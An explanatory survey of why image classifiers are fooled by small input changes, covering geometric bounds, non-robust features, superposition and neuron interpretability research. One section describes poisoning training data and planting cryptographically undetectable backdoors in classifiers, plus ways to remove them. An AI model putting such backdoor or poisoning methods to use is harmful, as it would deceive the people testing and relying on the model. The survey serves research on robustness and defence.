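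In principle, a classifier can avoid the gap between 0.6% and 0.02% by replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and labeling that image instead. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the smallest change that fools such a classifier is at least half as large as the smallest change that fools it when the changed image must also be one the generator can produce.

The theorem applies to people as well as networks, so if small changes to an image don't alter what people see, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions.

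### A bound that depends on how spread out a class is

Shafahi and colleagues did without a generator. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class. Let P be the probability that it mislabels a random image of the class, or that some image within L2 distance ε of it gets a different label. Then

P ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

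U is the class's maximum probability density in the cube. It is 1, the smallest possible value, when the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, and 1,000,000 when the class is spread evenly over a millionth of it. The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected using the proof.

When ε = 1 and U = 1, the subtracted term is 0.0432/6.283, or 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the class's images are mislabelled or have an adversarial example within distance 1. If U is instead 1,000,000, the term is about 6,878 and the bound is below zero, so it gives no information.

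A larger budget can make up for a larger U, and at ε = 2.25 the bound for U = 1,000,000 is back to 99%. But in 3,072 dimensions, a millionth of the cube is still a large region, equal in volume to a cube with sides of 0.9955. If a class kept every number within half of its range, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072, and the bound could stay below zero until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two images of random static.

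The formula is the same under the L∞ norm, but the usual values of ε are far too small for it to be useful. For example, it gives no information at ε = 8/255, even when U is 1.

This theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so unlike Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem, it applies to perfect classifiers. When a class is spread over much of the cube, many of its images lie close to images that belong to another class. The classifier may therefore be labeling some of the guaranteed adversarial examples correctly.

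Shafahi and colleagues also questioned whether high dimension is the cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 distance needed to fool every possible classifier. The L2 norm of the image also doubles, so the change per pixel stays the same. Standard networks were much more fragile on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained networks followed the theorem closely. The extra fragility therefore came from standard training, not an unavoidable limit.

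CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels, but networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues suggested this was because photographs vary more than digits, which gives their classes a lower maximum probability density, U.

### When robust classifiers can exist

These theorems assume that the inputs are spread out. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that natural images might all lie deep inside their classes, far from any boundary, even if most points in the space are close to one.

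Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier withstands every change of L2 length up to ε on all but a share δ of them. At least one class must then have all but a share δ of its inputs in a region with a volume of at most

C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is below 10⁻¹³³. Inputs that withstand the attack must lie further than ε inside the classifier's boundary, and removing a layer of that thickness from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume.

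A small volume is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes' regions are also more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap, because it can assign everything within ε of a class's region to that class.

In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and the second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the two. An attacker who can move an input by at most 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across the cut. In high dimensions, almost none of the second class lies within 0.01 of the cut, so if the classes are equally common, the attacker succeeds on about 5% of inputs. Shafahi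 and colleagues' bound gives no information here because the density of the first class is infinite at P, which makes U infinite.

Both theorems are correct, but they apply to different kinds of data. Pal and colleagues proved only that a robust classifier exists, and training may not find it.

### Higher resolution, smaller changes

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether the classes in real image collections occupy such small regions, a property they call localisation. They used three datasets: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food, and 17,411 computer-generated images to be sorted by which of ten programs made them. They shrank the originals to several sizes to vary the resolution without changing the subject matter.

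To measure localisation, they fitted the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume)/n

The typical side of the box is then e to the power −λ. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for the food classes and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the computer-generated ones. At λ = 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information until the typical change per pixel reaches about half the full range.

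These volumes are rough. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering far fewer originals. The box around the whole seed dataset also shrank, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31. Much of the localisation therefore seems to come from features that all the images share, such as similar neighbouring pixels, rather than from differences between classes.

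If localisation were enough to make networks robust, attacks should become harder as resolution rises. To test this, the researchers trained 192 networks at 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels. They used MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, each either undefended or defended by adversarial training, JPEG compression or noise removal. For each network, they recorded the size of the change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the root-mean-square change per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, for the most robust network at each resolution.

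| Resolution | Vegetable seeds | Food | Computer-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 128×128 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 256×256 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 400×400 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The change per pixel fell on all three datasets, but the total L2 length of the change rose because there were more pixels to alter. The L2 length rose from 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds and from 2.0 to 5.2 for the food. Whether attacks became "easier" therefore depends on the measure. Change per pixel is the more natural measure here, since it would stay constant if each pixel were replaced by a block of identical ones.

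Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that, as dimension rises, the extra change needed to reach a chosen wrong label becomes negligible compared with the change needed to reach any wrong label. Their proof assumes that U stays bounded, which their localisation results contradict. In the experiments, the mean squared change for a targeted attack was still 2.3 to 3.9 times as large as for an untargeted attack at the highest resolution.

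The study doesn't explain why attacks need less change per pixel as classes become more localised. The distance between classes may matter more than their volume, but the researchers considered that distance impractical to measure for real images. The design of the networks could also be the cause, which the researchers left as an open question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry is probably not a sufficient explanation.

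### How many examples and parameters robustness needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training data may be too limited to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of points in d dimensions, one centred at θ and the other at −θ, with random noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner reverses the sign of examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

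Suppose d is 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 3.72. Weights learned from a single example are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over so many coordinates, and the classifier errs on about 1 in 10,000 new points. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 prevents this cancellation by pushing every coordinate against the sign of its weight. The attack is stronger because the noise has made the weights about three times as large, on average, as they should be, and the classifier errs on about 98% of points. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the same attack causes errors on about 2 in 10,000 points.

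Schmidt and colleagues studied data drawn from two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with a standard deviation σ proportional to the fourth root of d. They proved that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness to changes of up to ε in each coordinate grows roughly as ε²√d. No learning algorithm can do much better on this data.

The number of training examples needed is different for other data. If every coordinate is either 1 or −1, like the mostly black or white pixels of MNIST, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two. Rounding removes small changes, so one example is again enough. This method doesn't work for CIFAR-10. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, it labelled 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 percentage points below its result on attacked training images.

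Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that smoothness also has a cost in parameters. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input moves. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy labels of d-dimensional inputs more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(nd/p)

With 50,000 images of 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 parameters can fit the labels, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least about 55. Lowering it to about 1 takes roughly 150 million parameters. These figures leave out a constant factor. The law also assumes concentrated inputs, so for photographs the relevant dimension may be much smaller than the number of pixel values. Even with enough parameters, a network can still be far from smooth.

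The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) conclude from such results that robust training needs both a lot of data and a lot of parameters.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

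Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes the mean to −0.03y, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

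A classifier that combines the two kinds of feature still has to trade accuracy on ordinary data for robust accuracy. Suppose the strong feature is 1 and the weak features point to −1. In ordinary data, this combination means that the label is −1 and the strong feature is misleading, which happens for 5% of the inputs with that label. Under attack, it occurs for 95% of the inputs labelled 1. Answering 1 is therefore wrong in ordinary data but right under attack, where the combination is 19 times as common. Each percentage point of error on ordinary data can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

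The conflict arises because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If it always matched the label, a classifier could rely on it alone and achieve perfect clean and robust accuracy. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches the similar conclusion that the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features in the models it analyses. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off can exist, but they did not prove that it exists for photographs. In experiments, networks trained to be robust have lost clean accuracy, but limited data or imperfect training could also explain the loss.

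### Failures that someone has planted

Someone who tampers with the training data can also add failures on purpose. Mahloujifar and colleagues applied concentration to the training set, treating each example as one coordinate. They proved that, for any deterministic learning algorithm and any chosen test input, an attacker can make an error on that input almost certain by replacing roughly √m of the m training examples, provided the error already had a non-negligible probability. The replacement examples can all have correct labels.

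Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that an attacker who controls the whole training process can plant a backdoor, a hidden failure that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The theorem covers any classifier when testers can only send queries, and certain simple networks with many random weights when testers can also inspect the weights. A network can therefore seem robust in every practical test even though every input has an adversarial example close by.

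In 2024 Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, if the true answers follow a linear rule, the user can run the network on several random inputs whose answers together determine the answer for the original input. The attacker cannot prepare all of those inputs in advance, so the backdoor is unlikely to affect the result. The method needs no access to the weights, but the user must know that the true answers nearly follow a suitable rule, such as a linear or polynomial one. Nobody knows of such a rule for recognising objects in photographs.

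## Experiments on why small changes fool networks

Theorems about high-dimensional space don't explain why ordinary networks are so much more fragile than they have to be. To find out why, researchers have changed one thing at a time, such as the training images or the width of a layer, and measured the effect on robustness. Their experiments support two main explanations. Networks may rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse. Networks may also store so many features in so few dimensions that the features interfere with one another.

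### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst change δ within the budget to every image:

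average of [ minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is called "non-robust". The many weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task are examples. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both reduce the loss.

To find out whether real photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list such features pixel by pixel, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter and treated the activations in its last hidden layer as the robust features. They rebuilt every training image x as follows:

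1. Record the activations that x produces in the adversarially trained network.
2. Pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image in 1,000 gradient steps to bring its activations as close as possible to those of x.
4. Give the result the label of x.

Because the starting image is random, anything left over from it is unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on the rebuilt images, without adversarial examples, and tested it on normal CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. The table shows accuracy on the test images before and after attacks with two L2 budgets. If the attacker spreads the larger budget, 0.5, evenly, each colour value changes by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

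| Training method and images | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

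Ordinary training on the changed images therefore produced a fairly robust network. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Its robustness still came indirectly from adversarial training, which had produced the filter, and it was much less robust than the adversarially trained network. But the result shows that ordinary training does not make a network fragile on every dataset.

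In the control, images rebuilt with the standard network mostly looked like their random starting images, so a picture labelled "frog" might look like a truck. A network trained on these images still labelled 87.7% of normal test images correctly.

### Training on images whose labels look wrong

A second experiment tested whether the changes an attacker makes are enough to teach a network the classes. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to alter every training image:

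1. Choose a target class t for the image.
2. Change the image within an L2 budget of 0.5, in 100 steps, so that the standard network labels it t.
3. Replace the image's original label with t.
4. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels, then test it on normal images with the correct labels.

In one set, they gave each image a random target class. In another, they shifted every class to the next one on the list, so all the cats were labeled "deer" and all the dogs "frogs". To a person, both sets would look like clear photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog and bird.

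| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10%. The shifted set gives lower scores but better evidence. In the random-target set, a small change could add a trace of a visible feature of the target class, and a network might learn from that. Gabriel Goh showed that this leakage can occur. In the shifted set, learning from visible features leads to wrong answers. A network that had learned "things with cat ears are deer" would call normal cats deer and score close to zero. The new network labelled 43.7% of test images correctly, and for those images it must have relied mainly on what it learned from the alterations. The alterations therefore contain patterns that also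 occur in normal photographs of the target class.

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a change that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on a shifted set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that learned most from this set.

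They then worked out a simplified case in which they could calculate what robust training does. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first has an average of y and a variance of 1. The second has an average of only 0.1y, but its variance is 0.0025, so it predicts the label better. The most accurate classifier multiplies each number by its average (for y = 1) divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an input at the centre of its class lies only 0.125 from the decision boundary. Robust training in this model has the same effect as replacing each variance v by a larger one:

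v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

Here λ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances become 1.19 and 0.117, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.85. The classifier is more robust, since the distance to the boundary grows about sixfold to 0.77, but accuracy falls to 86% because the classifier loses most of the information in its best feature.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

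The online journal Distill published a set of comments on these experiments in August 2019. In one of them, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. Ordinary PGD pushes an image of a dog towards "airplane" and may make it bluer along the way, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design, called ResNet18. Each step of the attack lowered the sum

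loss of the attacked network for the target label + average loss of the ten others for the correct label

so the search favoured changes that fooled the attacked network and left the others unaffected. He then tested the altered images on a freshly trained network. He also repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, training another network on the altered images and their shifted labels.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Also fools a fresh network | Retrained network gives the correct label | Retrained network gives the shifted label |
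|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network. A network trained on them learned to give the visible objects the shifted labels, as a person would, so it failed on normal images. His PGD results are also weaker than those of Ilyas and colleagues, although his L2 budget was five times as large. With the L∞ budget, the retrained network relied on the visible object more often than on the alteration. How much a network learns from adversarial examples therefore depends on the attack and its settings.

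Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by nearly 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels. Changes of only 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile later as its decision boundary bent to fit the wrong labels.

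The original researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, replied in the same issue in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They accepted that some adversarial examples come from flaws in a network and said they had never meant to deny it. They argued that useful non-robust features also exist, so repairing such flaws won't remove every adversarial example. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer to other networks and that networks trained on them learned nothing useful, which is what the researchers' account of transfer predicts.

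Eric Wallace also objected that the new network might simply be copying the old one through its mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiments also work when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, those features must help with normal images, because otherwise it would do badly on them. This reply seems right, but it doesn't establish what the features are. Nakkiran had complained that the formal definition of non-robust features is too loose, since for any robust feature it is possible to construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data. The evidence for non-robust features therefore comes more from the retraining results than from the definition.

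### More features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues treated features as patterns in the data and said little about how a network stores them. Researchers who study networks' internals often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer of 20 units can have only 20 perpendicular directions. If it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

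Let vᵢ be the direction for feature i, with length 1, and let aᵢ be the strength of that feature in the input. The layer's activations are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read off feature j, the network measures how far the activations extend along vⱼ, which gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every i other than j

The sum is the interference. The dot product vᵢ·vⱼ is 0 for perpendicular directions and moves towards 1 or −1 as they line up.

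Suppose a network has two units and three classes, with directions (1, 0) for "frog", (0, 1) for "truck", and (1, −1)/√2 for "bird". The correct label is the class with the most evidence in the input. The bird direction overlaps with the frog direction by 0.71 and with the truck direction by −0.71, so evidence for "bird" also raises the frog score and lowers the truck score.

| | Frog | Truck | Bird |
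|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original input | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Network's scores | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.085 |
| Network's scores | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

"Truck" still has the most evidence after the attack, but the network outputs "frog". With three perpendicular directions, the scores would equal the evidence and the output would still be "truck".

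On ordinary inputs, most features are absent and the interference stays small, but an attacker can raise many features a little at once, in combinations that ordinary inputs never contain. If 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly through 20 dimensions, the squares of one direction's dot products with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20, or 5. A change of fixed L2 length in the features can then move a reading √5, or about 2.2, times as far as it could if the directions were perpendicular. This increase is modest for a single layer, but in a deep network the errors from each layer feed into the next.

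### Changing how tightly features are packed

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might make networks fragile, and found some support for this in very small models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment. Their model compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct all 100:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ(Wx) + b)

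W is the table of weights, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often features appear in the data. When every feature is present in every input, the model does best by representing only a few of them well. Packing many features together adds little error when each is usually absent, because they seldom interfere. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, with the probability that a feature is present ranging from 1.0 to 0.1. They then attacked each model with a change chosen to increase the reconstruction error, with an L2 length 10% of the average input's.

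Models that packed in more features were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each feature's interference with its partner is then negative, and ReLU removes it.

Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs, so superposition may not be the only cause of the difference. Gorton and Lewis argued that sparser inputs should, if anything, make attacks harder. They also ran the experiment in reverse by training models on an equal mix of normal and adversarial examples. For the same data, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features packed into each dimension. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training.

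The adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. So the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number, or adversarial training must also help in some other way.

Gorton and Lewis could test real networks in only one direction, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in them. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. If the layer packs in more features, an autoencoder limited to a fixed number of active features should reconstruct the activations less accurately.

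The reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks, whether 8, 16 or 32 active features were allowed. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition. However, activations that carry less information, or vary in fewer directions, would also be easier to reconstruct. Adversarial training makes a network ignore some patterns, so it could lower the error regardless of the angles between the remaining features.

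Gorton and Lewis also counted active features before and after an attack. In the last stage of the network, a normal image activated 126 dictionary features on average, and an image altered by PGD activated 351. Images altered by the one-step attack activated 128. The increase under PGD is consistent with interference, but an autoencoder may also need more features to describe activations unlike those it learned from. They concluded that superposition is probably a major cause of adversarial examples, though they couldn't say how large a share it explains.

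### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If interference causes the errors, the overlaps between features should predict which changes an attacker will make. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task like the one with frogs, trucks and birds. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The researchers recalculated the right answer after every attack and counted the attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right one.

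Their network first multiplies the input by a table of weights Wₑ, which squeezes it into a narrow layer, or bottleneck. It then scores each class c with a list of weights w_c. To move the answer from class j to class k, an attacker wants to raise the score of k relative to j. A change δ raises that difference by (w_k − w_j)·(Wₑδ). For a fixed L2 length, the best δ points in the direction

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

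In the frog example, the best attack from truck to frog changes the evidence for frog, truck and bird in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. The largest change is to the bird evidence, even though bird is neither the original class nor the target. If the bird direction were (1, 1)/√2 instead, bird evidence would raise the frog and truck scores equally, so the attack would not change it. That network would have the same number of dimensions and classes as the original, so the degree of compression alone doesn't determine the attack.

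Stevinson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the direction this formula gives and the changes that PGD found. The cosine is 1 when the directions match exactly and about 0 for a random direction. It was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows a gradient, so the two were almost bound to agree. Square Attack is a harder test because it doesn't use gradients. The cosine between its changes and the formula's direction was 0.55 in the largest network.

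Widening the bottleneck gave stronger evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each budget tested found no adversarial example. With 5 dimensions, robust accuracy was 87% for 10 classes, 59% for 15 and 34% for 20. With 2 dimensions, it was 11% for 8 classes, so crowding mattered more than the number of classes.

The experiment on transfer changed the correlations in the data. Seven classes shared 2 dimensions, and the researchers trained networks from different random starting weights:

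- When evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time.
- When evidence for certain pairs of classes appeared together, the arrangements were more alike, and transfer rose to 33%.
- When all the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to appear together, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation, and transfer reached 98%.

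Rotating all the feature directions in the bottleneck together leaves the dot products between them unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. Attacks can therefore transfer between networks whose training data leads them to arrange their features in the same way.

Stevinson and colleagues then added a bottleneck just before the last layer of vision transformers. When an attack changed a model's classification from truck to car, for instance, it also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. The researchers measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted these score changes for classes other than the original and the target.

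| Dimensions in the bottleneck (CIFAR-10, ten classes) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

As the theory predicts, the correlation weakened when the bottleneck widened. Some correlation is unavoidable in 2 dimensions, though, because any movement in a plane changes all ten scores together. The trend also appeared without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

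Widening the bottleneck barely made the transformers more robust. Accuracy under adversarial changes of up to 2/255 rose only from 11.5% with 2 dimensions to 13.8% with 10, although the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50% to 77%, so the researchers concluded that adversarial fragility isn't just a result of having too little capacity. The small gain in adversarial accuracy also suggests that overlap in the last layer isn't the main cause of fragility in the wider networks. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but the experiment didn't change it. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

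### Features that adversarial training discards

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two explanations. Elimadi proposed that adversarial training makes a model discard its non-robust features. The model would then have fewer features to store, so they would overlap less.

Elimadi used the same model as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 units, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than standard ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. To see which features the models dropped, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them faint. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 faint features every time, while standard models dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity.

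The match is exact, but the test makes an exact match easy to get. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average input's length, which is about 1 or more on this data. A faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can overwhelm it, and the model loses little by ignoring it. The model also reconstructs its inputs rather than classifying them, so "non-robust" here means faint, whereas Ilyas and colleagues meant a pattern that predicts a label. Elimadi acknowledges that this is only an approximation.

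If the proposal is right for real networks, adversarial training could have made Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 more robust by removing fragile features, and the drop in superposition could be a side effect. An experiment that changes only adversarial training can't show whether the drop in superposition caused the robustness.

### Are single neurons mixed?

Superposition became a popular idea partly because it seemed to explain why individual neurons, the single units of a hidden layer, are hard to interpret. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated one unit with those that most strongly activated a random mixture of units. The images in each set seemed to share a theme. The researchers concluded that meaning belongs to the space of activations as a whole, not to individual units. In a well-known later example of a neuron that is hard to interpret, one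 unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network used in much of the early work. Cammarata blamed problems in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise reported that neurons in language models are sparse and that a short description can cover what one does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders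 do.

Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), looked at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron made the same contribution to unrelated prompts, adding the name "John" both when a prompt concerned John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when a prompt asked who wrote one of the Gospels.

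These findings challenge the idea that unrelated features share a neuron, but superposition is the broader claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that each neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a shared list called the residual stream. Even if every neuron represents a single feature, the directions they add can overlap in the stream. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which chooses among more than 128,000 pieces of text using a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for those pieces can't all be perpendicular.

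Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons, and doubts that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. But the small models that link superposition to adversarial examples have a bottleneck more like the residual stream than like a layer of neurons, so clean neurons wouldn't contradict them. An average of 1% is also weak evidence about the worst case, since an attacker looks for inputs that produce unusual combinations. Cammarata's argument is more of a problem for the ResNet18 experiment, because if flaws in a network's design can make its layers look tangled, a sparse autoencoder's error may partly reflect those flaws.

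The potential for interference also depends on how many neurons are active at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 language models by switching off the weakest neurons until the models' loss rose by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, so larger models combine far more contributions at once.

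### Predictions that separate the explanations

Many of the results fit both main explanations. Attacks would transfer between networks that shared either non-robust features or arrangements of features. Adversarial training should remove fragile features under the first explanation and reduce overlap between features under the second, and Elimadi's model showed both changes.

A classifier without hidden layers has no hidden features to pack together, yet the one-step attack fooled such a classifier on almost every MNIST digit, as the linear explanation predicts. Superposition therefore can't be necessary for adversarial examples. Nakkiran's black and white images show that non-robust features aren't necessary either, because a network can become fragile just by fitting wrong labels.

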